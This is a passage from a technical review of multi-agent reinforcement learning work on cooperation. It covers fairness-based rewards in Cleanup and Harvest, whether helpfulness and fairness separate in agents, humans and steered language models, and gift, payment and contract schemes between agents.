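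In their experiments, the agents started untrained, and their returns in Unfair Coins became nearly identical. Whether that is the best outcome depends on the standard. The equal division is best for the worst-off agent, but its total is 44% below the highest possible, and (18, 6) ranks higher under proportional fairness. FCGrad is designed to equalize returns, although Kim and Sycara evaluate it partly by the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the product of the returns.

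The other two tests were Cleanup and Harvest with four agents. In each game, two agents always started close to the apples and two started further away. The table gives Gini coefficients, averaged over four training runs and calculated by dividing by *N*.

| Training | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Group's average reward | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
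| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | **0.087** |
| Weighted sum of the two gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | **0.010** | **0.223** | 0.093 |

(With two agents, this version of the coefficient can exceed 0.5 only if somebody's return is negative. The selfish agents in Unfair Coins score 0.509, and the green agent often lost points when the red one took its coins.)

In Cleanup, training on the group's average return led one agent to monopolise the apples while another mostly cleaned. With FCGrad, all four agents earned fairly similar amounts, and the group's average return was about as high. In Harvest, FCGrad had the highest average, geometric mean and minimum return of the methods tested. Inequity aversion had a slightly lower Gini coefficient, meaning its agents' returns were more equal, but they collected few apples.

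The weighted sum is the most informative comparison, because it is FCGrad without the treatment of conflicts. In Cleanup, most of the improvement over group reward comes from the weighted sum, which lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.558 to 0.266. Treating conflicts lowers it only a little further, to 0.223, and with four training runs that difference could easily be luck. The treatment of conflicts matters more in Harvest, where it lowers the coefficient from 0.146 to 0.093. The weighted sum also needed different weights for each game. The group's gradient got a weight of 0.5 in Unfair Coins, 0.7 in Cleanup and 0.8 in Harvest.

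Like inequity aversion, FCGrad requires every agent to know the others' rewards during training. It also shares the difficulty Demir and colleagues found with unequal agents, because it treats any below-average return as a disadvantage to correct, whatever the reason.

In Cleanup, Xu and colleagues, like Kim and Sycara, measure only how evenly the agents divide the apples, not the cleaning. Their fairness scores would not reflect an agent doing much more than its share of the cleaning unless the cleaning also left it with fewer apples.

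## Whether cooperation separates into helpfulness and fairness

A group in Cleanup has to clean the river and divide both the cleaning and the apples. A designer could treat this as one problem of cooperation or as two, getting agents to help each other and getting them to share evenly. Here, helpfulness means giving weight to others' rewards regardless of how they are distributed, while a fairness preference gives weight to how evenly rewards are distributed, regardless of their total.

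If the two are separate, a designer should be able to change one without disturbing the other. That requires two independent settings with these effects:

| | Total work or output | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| More helpfulness | rises | stays the same |
| More fairness | stays the same | rises |

Some earlier results conflict with the top row. When McKee and colleagues trained complete altruists in Harvest, total returns rose but equality fell from 0.90 to 0.29. Their agents had only one setting, the target angle, so the experiment couldn't show whether a second setting would have restored equality.

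### A reward with two settings

Wei and colleagues built a reward that has both settings. (The paper is formatted for a 2022 conference, and they posted it as a preprint in July 2026.) With two agents, each one trains on

((1 − *w*) × own<sup>ρ</sup> + *w* × other's<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here *w* is the altruism weight and ρ is the equality exponent, which can be at most 1. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function and have used it to describe how people give money away. The table shows the score for rewards of 8 and 2 when both agents count equally (*w* = 0.5).

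| Exponent | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8 + 2)/2 | 5 |
| 0 | √(8 × 2) | 4 |
| −1 | 2/(1/8 + 1/2) | 3.2 |
| −∞ | the lower reward | 2 |

An even split of (5, 5) scores 5 at every exponent, so a lower exponent penalizes inequality more. At an exponent of 1 there is no penalty, and the formula is the weighted sum that Peysakhovich and Lerer used. At an exponent of 0 with equal weights, the score ranks outcomes by the product of the rewards, which is proportional fairness. Wei and colleagues mistakenly write that agents with an exponent of 0 ignore inequality.

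The formula limits how independent the two settings can be. If the altruism weight *w* is 0, the score is the agent's own reward, so the exponent has no effect on a selfish agent. If the exponent is −∞, the score is the lower of the two rewards for any *w* strictly between 0 and 1, so changing *w* within that range has no effect.

Between these extremes, each setting changes what the other is supposed to control. The exponent affects how much the agent values helping. If the weights are again equal and the agent has 8 points to its partner's 2, the agent values a point for its partner as much as a point for itself at an exponent of 1, four times as much at 0, and 16 times as much at −1. If the agent has 2 points and its partner has 8, it values a point for its partner equally at 1, a quarter as much at 0, and a sixteenth as much at −1. Lowering the exponent therefore makes an agent more helpful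 to a poorer partner and less helpful to a richer one.

The altruism weight, in turn, affects which division the agent prefers. If an agent could divide 10 points as it liked, it would get the highest score by keeping these amounts:

| Altruism weight | Exponent 0.6 | Exponent 0.2 | Exponent −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | under 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

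A lower exponent brings an agent's preferred division closer to even, but the agent prefers an exactly even split only at a weight of 0.5. For Cleanup, Wei and colleagues chose a weight of 0.7 and an exponent of 0.2, so each agent would rather keep about a quarter of the points and leave the rest to its partner. Since two such agents each favor the other, they can end up with equal shares although neither is trained to aim for them.

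Negative returns are a problem for this formula, as for the product of returns. Wei and colleagues therefore apply it separately to gains and to the size of losses, then subtract the result for losses from the result for gains. This reverses the effect of the exponent on losses. At an exponent of 0 and equal weights, losses of 5 and 5 score −5, while losses of 8 and 2 score −4, so the agent scores higher when losses are uneven. The reversal may matter early in training, when returns are negative.

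### Results in Cleanup

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 50,000 episodes, with ten training runs for each method. They made the game harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time. In the table, output is total reward per step, and the equality scores use the *N* − 1 version of the Gini coefficient.

| Training reward | Output | Equality | Total labour | Evenness of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
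| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Group reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Combined reward | **0.31** | **0.77** | **0.30** | **0.74** |

The results initially suggest two separate effects. Compared with selfish training, group reward increased labour by more than half but made returns much less equal, because one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. Inequity aversion left labour about the same and made returns more equal. The combined reward increased both labour and equality.

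But the combined reward has both more altruism and more concern for equality than group reward, so the table can't show which of these made the difference. Group reward here is the average of the two agents' rewards, which is Wei and colleagues' formula with a weight of 0.5 and an exponent of 1.

The combined reward also produced 72% more output than group reward with only 7% more labour, possibly because the labour measure counts every use of the cleaning action, even when it removes no waste. A full-time cleaner may therefore spend many steps firing at clean water. Another possible reason is that a single harvester can pick apples only as fast as it can reach them. If sharing the work more evenly raised output, then fairness affected the total as well as the division, and the bottom row of the test fails too.

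The agents also shared the work less evenly when it was easier. Wei and colleagues counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the cleaning action at least 50 times per episode. With the combined reward, both agents were cleaners in nine of the ten runs, but in only six when the beam always worked, perhaps because one agent could then keep the river clean enough alone.

### Changing one setting at a time

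The more informative experiments varied one setting while holding the other fixed, again with two agents and ten runs for each combination.

| Setting varied | Setting held fixed | Total labour | Evenness of labour | Equality of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism weight, from 0.1 to 0.9 | exponent 0.6 | rose | rose, then collapsed at the extreme | collapsed at the extreme |
| Exponent, from 1 down to −0.2 | altruism weight 0.7 | no significant change | rose | rose |

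The fairness setting made both returns and labour more even without noticeably changing how much work the agents did, although a small change might not show up in ten runs. The altruism setting did not separate the two effects, because it changed both the amount of labour and how evenly the agents shared it.

The collapse at the extreme fits the preferred divisions above. With a weight of 0.9 and an exponent of 0.6, each agent does best when its partner gets almost everything, which could push the pair into unequal roles like those McKee and colleagues' complete altruists took on. Xu and colleagues also found that an intermediate altruism weight worked better than full altruism.

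On this evidence, helpfulness and fairness separate in only one direction. A designer can divide the work more evenly without reducing the total, but adding altruism to increase the total can eventually make the division less even. The evidence for the first result comes only from runs with an altruism weight of 0.7. A full test would try a grid of combinations of altruism weight and exponent, to see whether changing the exponent still has no effect on total labour when the agents are less altruistic.

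### Harvest

In Harvest, the fairness setting mattered little. The table comes from one training run per method, with two agents.

| Training reward | Output | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Group reward | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Combined reward | **0.72** | 0.96 |

The selfish agents' outcomes were already almost perfectly equal, so the fairness setting had little inequality to reduce. Their problem was overharvesting. Under the three methods other than the combined reward, output rose early in training and then fell, and by the end the agents were stripping the field. The combined reward avoided this decline and ended with output close to the other methods' earlier peaks.

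Raising the altruism weight reduced the decline and eventually removed it. Wei and colleagues saw no significant difference in performance between exponents of 1 and −1. An exponent of −10 helped somewhat but didn't fully solve the problem. They varied the altruism weight with two agents but the exponent with five, so the two effects are hard to compare.

### Other explanations for the results

The combined reward had advantages unrelated to its two motives. Wei and colleagues searched for good values of both of its settings and chose a different exponent for each game (0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest). Group reward has no settings to adjust, and they don't describe a similar search for the inequity aversion penalties.

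The methods also compare different quantities. The combined reward uses each agent's return from the current step onwards, while inequity aversion uses rewards the agents have already received. Looking ahead could help an agent learn to clean, whatever weight it gives to equality, because apples grow some time after the cleaning. The difference matters only for inequity aversion, because for group reward, averaging the agents' rewards and then adding them up over time gives the same result as adding first. Running inequity aversion on returns would show how much of the gap comes from this change alone.

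None of this affects the comparisons between different exponents, because they all used the same algorithm. They are therefore better evidence than the comparisons between methods about whether cooperation separates into helpfulness and fairness.

The trained agents also tended not to punish free riders, which Wei and colleagues list as a limitation. It is therefore unclear what would happen if one partner were selfish.

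### When the partner is selfish

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, studied that case in two-player games. One is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player can give up 1 point so that its partner gains 2. A player's strategy sets its probability of cooperating in the first round and, in later rounds, after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. At each learning step, a player tries a slightly different strategy and keeps it if it scores better on the player's objective.

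A selfish learner tries to maximize its own payoff. Under McAvoy and colleagues' alternative rule, a learner switches between trying to raise the players' total payoff and trying to reduce the gap between their payoffs. The wider the gap, the more likely the learner is to try to reduce it. About 6% of runs between two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, but most runs did when just one of the two learners used the new rule.

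Suppose both players start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal but low, so the player with the new rule starts cooperating sometimes to raise the total. If its partner exploits this, their payoffs diverge, and the player looks for strategies that close the gap. It can end up cooperating only when its partner has cooperated, which makes cooperation the selfish partner's best choice too.

McAvoy and colleagues also tested what happens without one of the two objectives:

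| Objectives of one player | Result against a selfish learner |
|---|---|
| Higher total and smaller gap | mostly mutual cooperation |
| Higher total only | the player cooperates unconditionally and its partner defects |
| Smaller gap only | equal but low payoffs |
| Higher own payoff and smaller gap | similar to two selfish learners |

A player that cares only about the total fails to get a high total when its partner defects. If it cooperates, it gets −1 and the defector gets 2, for a total of 1, whereas mutual cooperation would give them a total of 2. The two objectives are different, since they fail in different ways, but against a selfish partner neither works well without the other.

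In some other games, fairness can change only how the total is divided. In versions of Chicken where taking turns gives the highest total, one of two selfish learners usually ends up always giving way, which produces a high total but divides it unevenly. When one of them uses the new rule, they learn to take turns, which evens out the payoffs. Whether fairness also affects the total therefore depends on whether unfairness was lowering it.

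The same distinction affects which learning rules spread. In McAvoy and colleagues' evolutionary model, players copy rules that earn more. In the donation game above, selfish learning wins if players judge a rule after fewer than about 20 learning steps, but the new rule takes over if they wait for about 60. The new rule can't take over in games where selfish learners already reach the highest average payoff, because selection in the model depends on average payoffs, not on how players divide them.

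### The two motives in people

Behavioural economists have tried to separate generosity from aversion to inequality using the dictator game, in which one person divides money with a stranger who has no say. The ordinary game can't separate these motives, because someone who gives away half of $10 might want either to help the stranger or to split the money evenly. The total also stays at $10 however much the person gives.

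Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, solved this by changing the price of giving. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens that could be worth different amounts to the giver and the recipient. With 60 tokens, the possible motives lead to these payoffs (giver first):

| Motive | Token worth 1 if kept, 2 if given | Token worth 2 if kept, 1 if given |
|---|---|---|
| Highest own payoff | 60, 0 | 120, 0 |
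| Highest total | 0, 120 | 120, 0 |
| Equal payoffs | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |

A person who wants the highest total gives away every token when the recipient gains more from each one than the giver loses, and none when the recipient gains less. A person who wants equality gives more tokens when the recipient gains less from each one, because it then takes more of them to make the two shares equal.

Andreoni and Miller found that about 23% of their subjects were perfectly selfish, 14% always equalised payoffs, and 6% always maximised the total. When they assigned everyone else to the closest of these three types, the shares rose to 47%, 30% and 22%. So some people put equal payoffs ahead of a higher total, and others do the reverse.

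Nearly everyone chose consistently enough for a stable set of preferences to describe their choices. For people who didn't fit a type exactly, Andreoni and Miller used the same kind of formula that Wei and colleagues later gave their agents. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review of such models, explains the formula's two parameters. One measures how much more the giver cares about their own payoff than the recipient's, and the other measures the shape of the trade-off between the two payoffs.

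In *Individual Preferences for Giving* (2005), Fisman, Kariv and Markovits collected 50 decisions from each of 76 students, enough to fit the formula to each person separately. The estimates varied widely, but most of the students who cared about others prioritized raising the total over reducing differences. To show that people have two independent motives, rather than just different preferences, researchers would also have to check that one estimate is a poor predictor of the other.

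In 2002, the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin used a different model, in which the weight a person gives to someone else's payoff depends on who is ahead. If both weights are positive, the person is willing to help richer and poorer people alike. If the weight is positive when they are ahead but negative when they are behind, they dislike inequality in both directions. Suppose a person gets $5 whatever they choose, and can let someone else have either $5 or $9. A generous person would choose $9, while someone who dislikes inequality would choose $5. Like Fisman and colleagues, Charness and Rabin found that people cared more about raising total payoffs than about reducing differences.

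Still, some people will destroy money to reduce the gap between themselves and someone else. Andreoni and Miller gave one group fixed numbers of points, such as 10 for themselves and 130 for another person, and let them set the value of every point from nothing to 10 cents. At 10 cents, the chooser would get $1 and the other person $13, while at 6 cents they would get $0.60 and $7.80. In this group, 23% made choices that showed some jealousy or spite. Wei and colleagues' formula can't represent this preference, because for positive rewards it never gives a higher score when both agents receive less.

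Aversion to inequality can also stop people from cooperating. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against either a "generous" or an "extortionate" computer program, without knowing it was a program. People would have earned the most by always cooperating with either one, but doing so led to equal payoffs with the generous program and gave the extortionate program a much larger share. At first, people cooperated about 31% of the time with both programs. By the end, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program but only 33% of the time with the extortionate one. This difference disappeared when researchers told people they were playing against a computer.

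### Prompts and steering in language models

Language models can act on helpfulness and fairness separately when a prompt tells them which to follow. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) gave Charness and Rabin's dictator games to four models that are now old: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek. When told to care about efficiency, the models generally chose the highest total payoff, while those told to dislike inequality generally chose the smallest difference in payoffs. The main exception was a game where equality required a spiteful choice, which DeepSeek and Llama-3-70B did not make. *General Social Agents* (2025) also treats efficiency, self-interest and inequity aversion as separate parameters when it builds AI agents to imitate people in these games.

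These experiments show that models can tell the motives apart when a prompt names them. Researchers have begun to use steering vectors to study whether the motives are also separate inside a model. A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it writes. They usually calculate it by comparing the model's activity under two opposite instructions.

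In *Persona Vectors in Games* (March 2026), Sun and Zhang built a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. They had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas under instructions to be either altruistic or self-interested, and took the average difference in its internal activity between the two sets of instructions. Adding the vector raised the average gift in a $100 dictator game from $15 to as much as $55.

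A preference for equality can't easily explain a gift of $55, since that leaves the giver with less than the recipient. But most of the increase in giving moved the split closer to even, and the gap between the two shares fell from $70 to $10. Any vector that makes a model give more will look like it makes the model fairer until the gift reaches half, because each extra dollar up to that point makes the split more equal.

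Subtracting the vector had weaker effects, and subtracting a lot of it increased some offers. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one scale inside the model. If so, a designer can't assume that the same setting controls both.

The model's written answers didn't always match its choices. In a game where the model had earlier cost another player $100, strong steering tripled the altruism score that GPT-4.1-mini gave its answers but raised the payment by only half. In some games, steering with a forgiveness vector made the model sound more forgiving but made its choices less forgiving. Researchers testing for helpfulness or fairness therefore need to measure the model's choices directly.

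Sun and Zhang found one partial separation. Vectors built from the model's expectations of others changed its predictions about others more than the vectors for its own behaviour did. But Sun and Zhang built no vector for fairness, so their study can't show whether fairness and altruism separate.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (first posted April 2026). They compared the model's activity when a prompt called it a "generous" decision maker with its activity when a prompt called it a "selfish" one. They used a tool that breaks the activity into simpler features, then built a steering vector from the features that differed most consistently between the two cases.

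The vector came from the dictator game but also changed behaviour in other games. In a trust game, the model could send money to a partner, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. The model sent 16% of its money without steering, 43% with steering towards generosity, and 3% with steering towards selfishness. The vector also raised contributions to a public good. It had almost no effect on three arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't simply making the model answer with larger numbers.

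The most informative result about fairness comes from the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other rejects it. Steering towards generosity raised the lowest offer the model would accept. Greater concern for the proposer's payoff should have lowered it, because a rejection leaves the proposer with nothing too. The "generous" vector therefore seems to include something like a demand for equal treatment.

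This mixture is to be expected from how Zhang and colleagues built the vector. The model gave away 49% on average under the generous prompt and 22% under the selfish one, so the generous behaviour was also close to an even split.

Zhang and colleagues also ran dictator games where the recipient got a quarter of each dollar given, or four times as much. As in Andreoni and Miller's experiment, the motives then recommend different gifts out of $100:

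| Motive | Recipient gets a quarter | Recipient gets four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | $0 | $100 |
| Equal payoffs | $80 | $20 |

Steering towards generosity increased giving in these games as well. That rules out a simple concern for the total payoff, which would have reduced giving when the recipient got only a quarter of what the model gave. Steering could still have produced either a preference for equality or a general tendency to give. If it produced a preference for equality, the model should give more when each dollar is worth less to the recipient.

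Another way to look for a separation between helpfulness and fairness is to compare individual features. Zhang and colleagues labelled features by the words they make the model more likely to write, such as "zero" and "minimal" for self-interest or "split" and "equal" for fairness. Most of the fairness features were more active on reasoning problems, while self-interest features were also common among those more active on simpler judgements. The labels are rough, since a single match from a word list was enough, and none of them stands for giving something up to help others. To test whether the features affected giving, Zhang and colleagues changed the self-interest and fairness features together, so the experiment doesn't show what either group does alone.

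## Letting agents pay each other or sign contracts

The methods described so far give agents an objective other than their own reward from the game. That suits a designer who controls every agent, but a company with one agent in a shared environment may have no reason to include a rival's score in its agent's objective. Payments can change incentives even if each agent still maximizes only its own reward. If the agents eating apples in Cleanup can pass some of their reward to whoever cleans the river, cleaning can become worthwhile for the cleaner.

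### Gifts

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten agents in Harvest a new action that splits a gift of 1 point among the other agents within range. The agents also had the usual beam that removes a target for 25 steps. The researchers tried three sources for the points:

- Zero-sum: the giver loses whatever it gives.
- Fixed budget: each agent starts the episode with 40 points that it can only give away.
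- Replenishable budget: an agent gets 1 point to give away for every two apples it collects.

Both budgets add new reward to the game. A giver only had to detect whether another agent was in range. It couldn't tell the other agents apart, so it couldn't favour those that harvested with restraint.

Only zero-sum gifts helped. Groups with no gifts or with either type of gift budget collapsed from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500, as Perolat and colleagues had described. The zero-sum groups' performance dipped only briefly and peaked around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

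Much of this seems to have had little to do with generosity. Learning agents explore by acting at random, and under the zero-sum rule an agent that gives at random loses a point whenever another agent is in range. Lupu and Precup think the agents learned to shoot each other early to avoid these losses, so they could already aim well when apples became scarce. But for part of training, zero-sum agents also harvested more sustainably even when the researchers switched off both the beam and the gifts, which may mean gifts had encouraged restraint.

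By the end of training, the agents had almost stopped giving under all three rules. Each agent does better by accepting gifts and keeping its own points. The fully trained agents in every group overharvested when the beam and gifts were switched off. Equality scores, which counted gifts as part of each agent's return, ended up about the same with or without gifting.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) point out in *Get It in Writing* that gifts cannot change a game's equilibria. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent might offer to reward its partner for cooperating, but it gains nothing by paying once the partner has cooperated.

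Gifts can still help agents reach a good equilibrium that already exists. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), agents learning to play Stag Hunt can give each other gifts during training. A gift reduces the partner's risk, which makes the partner more willing to try hunting the stag.

### Choosing whom to pay

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Yang and colleagues present LIO, a method in which each agent learns an incentive function that sets its payments to the others based on their actions. Each agent therefore has to observe everyone's actions. It improves its function by working out how its payments affect the recipients' learning. The payments aren't deducted from the payer's own reward, so they add to the total reward in the game.

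Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, require agents to pay from what they earn. In their method, LASE, each agent gives away a share of its reward at every step, and the share for each recipient depends on how much that recipient has just helped. The payer estimates its own expected return given what everyone did, then compares this with what it would have expected on average, given the recipient's likely actions:

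share = (expected return − average over the recipient's likely actions) / ((*N* − 1) × range)

The range is the gap in expected return between the recipient's most and least helpful actions. Suppose that in a group of four, an agent expects a return of 10 if one partner cleans and 4 if that partner harvests, and considers the two equally likely. The average is 7 and the range is 6. If the partner cleans, it receives (10 − 7)/(3 × 6), or one sixth of the agent's reward at that step. If the partner harvests, the formula gives a negative number, which LASE replaces with zero.

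The payer has to see the other agents' actions but doesn't need to see their rewards. It also has to predict what they will do, which it does by estimating what they can see.

Oddly, the formula rewards help only if it exceeds expectations, so a completely reliable cleaner would earn nothing from a payer that predicted its behavior perfectly. If the agent in the example had been certain that its partner would clean, the average would have been 10 and the payment zero. Payments did not fall to zero in Kong and colleagues' four-agent version of Cleanup, where agents gave away about 35% of their reward late in training.

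LASE groups avoided the collapse into general defection in Cleanup and Coins, though agents trained on group reward earned more in both games. LIO did poorly in these games and two others, but those results come from the developers of a competing method.

A more informative test put one LASE agent in Cleanup with three selfish learners. Its payments led one of them to start cleaning. When an agent trained on group reward replaced the LASE agent, the group earned a similar total, but the replacement did all the cleaning and earned nothing. LASE also gave larger shares to a partner that always cleaned than to one that always went for apples, so it was harder to exploit than an unconditional altruist.

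### Payments that adjust to the rewards

A payment large enough to encourage cooperation can become too small if the game's rewards grow. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found that LIO agents cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its original payoffs but did much worse after the researchers rescaled the payoffs without changing the dilemma.

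Their method, DRIVE, calculates payments from differences between the agents' rewards. An agent whose last step went at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The reporting agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it sent from its own reward.

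In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of the report, a defector that keeps exploiting a cooperator reports its payoff of 5. The cooperator, whose payoff has averaged 1, replies with 1 − 5 = −4. This moves 4 from the defector to the cooperator, so they swap payoffs: the defector ends up with 5 − 4 = 1 and the cooperator with 1 + 4 = 5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does. If all the payoffs were ten times larger, the payment would be too.

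The full swap requires repeated exploitation. If the two agents have cooperated for a long time, the victim's average is close to 3 when the other first defects. The victim's reply is about −2, so a single defection leaves the defector with about 3, the same as for cooperating.

With more than two agents, the payments don't balance. If a defector exploits two neighbours that have each averaged 1, it loses only 4 points, because only the lowest reply counts, but each neighbour gains 4, so the exchange adds 4 points to the total.

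Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. With constant rewards, agents trained with DRIVE cooperated about as well as those trained with MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. They then made the rewards grow steadily, grow in steps, shrink or oscillate during training. These changes barely affected DRIVE, except for brief dips when oscillating rewards came close to zero. MATE got worse in almost every case, and LIO maintained its performance only in four-agent Coins. All agents' rewards changed by the same factor, so these tests don't show what happens when only some agents' rewards change.

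### A contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Agents can also agree on payments in advance. Suppose two players sign a contract that says if one defects and the other cooperates, the defector must pay the cooperator *t* points. If both defect, neither pays.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1 + *t*, 5 − *t* |
| **Defect** | 5 − *t*, 1 + *t* | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − *t*, so the transfer must be at least 2. If the other player defects, the condition is 1 + *t* ≥ 2, so a transfer of 1 is enough. A transfer between 1 and 2 therefore removes the fear of being exploited but not the temptation to exploit. At exactly 2, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 either way. With any larger transfer, cooperating is strictly better whatever the other player does.

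With a transfer of 2.5, for example, both players should sign. If either refuses, they play the original game, both defect and each gets 2. If both sign, they cooperate and each gets 3, and neither has to pay. But the contract must bind both players. If it bound only one, the other could defect against a cooperating signer without paying and get 5 instead of 3.

Christoffersen and colleagues extend this idea to Markov games. One agent proposes a contract specifying payments that depend on the state and the agents' actions, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, they can still act as they like, but the payments happen automatically. An earlier kind of contract committed agents to particular actions, and they accepted it only if it increased their rewards from the original game. No agent would agree to clean under such a contract, since cleaning earns no reward.

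### Contracts in longer games

In Christoffersen and colleagues' Cleanup, an agent could propose a payment of up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste removed, which the other agents would fund equally. In Harvest, the contract required an agent to pay the rest of the group up to 10 points for taking an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby. In a third game, an ambulance stuck behind slower cars lost 100 points per step, while each car lost 1. The ambulance could offer to pay the cars for staying behind it at a merge.

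Learning to use contracts is difficult because an agent can't judge an offer until it knows how everyone would behave under it. Ordinary training was enough in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma but worked poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents. Christoffersen and colleagues address this problem with MOCA, which first trains the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then freezes their behaviour in the game and trains them to propose, accept and reject contracts.

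In nearly all the longer games, groups of two, four and eight agents trained with MOCA earned more than selfish agents or agents that could give gifts. They usually matched or beat a central controller trained to maximise total reward. Contracts can't produce a higher total than the best joint policy, so when the MOCA agents beat the controller, its training hadn't found that policy, probably because there were so many combinations of actions to search. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where selfish training worked best because the agents had so much space that they hardly got in each other's way.

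These contracts required the researchers to know which behaviour to pay for, and they relied on an accurate record of who cleaned and who took which apple. Agents can avoid some of these requirements by sharing a fixed proportion of their rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculate the largest share of their rewards that agents can keep while cooperation remains each agent's best choice, whatever the others do.

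In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose each agent keeps a share *s* of its own reward and receives 1 − *s* of its partner's. An agent then gets 3 if both cooperate and 5*s* + (1 − *s*) if it defects against a cooperator, so defecting is no better than cooperating only if *s* is at most 0.5. Against a defector, *s* only has to be at most 0.75, so each agent must give away at least half its reward for cooperation to be as good as defection in both cases. The altruism weight needed earlier was also 0.5, but here the partner actually receives the points. If both agents give away exactly half, they also end up with equal returns whatever they do.

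In larger groups, how much each player must give away depends on who affects whom. Willis and colleagues describe three-player games in which defecting earns a player 1 point and cooperating gives 3 points to others. If the 3 points are split between the other two players, each player can keep at most 60% of its reward. If the players form a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only the next, each can keep 75%, as long as it pays only the player it depends on.

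### Who gets the gain

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one that doesn't rely on threats an agent wouldn't carry out) achieves the highest possible total reward. The proof assumes that agents see the full state, a wide enough range of contracts is available, and only one agent can propose them.

That agent then takes the entire gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player gets 2 if it refuses, so the proposer can demand a signing fee of up to 1 point. The proposer then ends up with 4 and the other player with 2, instead of 3 each. Without a contract, both would get 2.

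The division can be even more extreme in the simplified Cleanup used earlier, where one agent can only clean and two can only harvest, collecting 6 apples each if the river is clean. Suppose that without a contract the cleaner doesn't clean, so everyone gets nothing. If a harvester proposes the contract, it can claim the other harvester's apples and offer the cleaner almost nothing. The outcome is close to (0, 12, 0), even though everyone agreed to it and the total is as high as possible. If the cleaner proposes the contract, it can take all 12.

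Letting several agents propose contracts can lower the total reward, though it would seem fairer. An agent may propose a contract that steers the game towards a state where it would lose less by refusing the next offer, so that it can demand more. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers if fairness matters, although this may also reduce total reward. The contracts in their experiments were much narrower than those in the theorem. Their main results give only the group's total reward, so it is unclear how evenly the agents shared it.

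### Whether payments count as fair treatment

In the Cleanup run that Kong and colleagues examined closely, one of the four LASE agents did all the cleaning and collected no apples, and the others paid it. Kong and colleagues count those payments when they conclude that LASE promotes fairness. Kim and Sycara object that a cleaner paid this way never receives any reward from the task itself, so they compare only task rewards.

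The simplified Cleanup shows how much this choice matters. Each harvester collects 6 apples and pays the cleaner the amount in the first column. The equality scores use the *N* − 1 version of the Gini coefficient.

| Payment from each harvester | Final returns (cleaner first) | Equality, task rewards only | Equality, payments included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 6, 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
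| 3 | 6, 3, 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Paying the cleaner doesn't change how it is treated if only task rewards count. If payments count too, the best of the three options is for each harvester to pay 2 points. A designer who wanted to reward each agent's contribution would instead choose 3 points from each harvester, which gives the cleaner its Shapley value of 6.

The published scores, which all use the version of the Gini coefficient that divides by *N*, also depend on this choice. Kong and colleagues report an equality score of 0.802 for LASE and 0.496 for agents trained on group reward, two of which earned nothing. When one agent in four has no task reward, the highest possible score on task rewards alone is 0.75, which requires the other three to collect equal amounts. LASE could still be more equal than group reward on this measure, but its score would be lower than 0.802.

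FCGrad, Kim and Sycara's method, had a Gini coefficient of 0.223 in Cleanup, or an equality score of 0.777. This is lower than LASE's score with payments but higher than the highest score the LASE run could have had without them. These comparisons don't show which method is fairer, because the two papers used different versions of Cleanup and Kim and Sycara did not test any gifting method.

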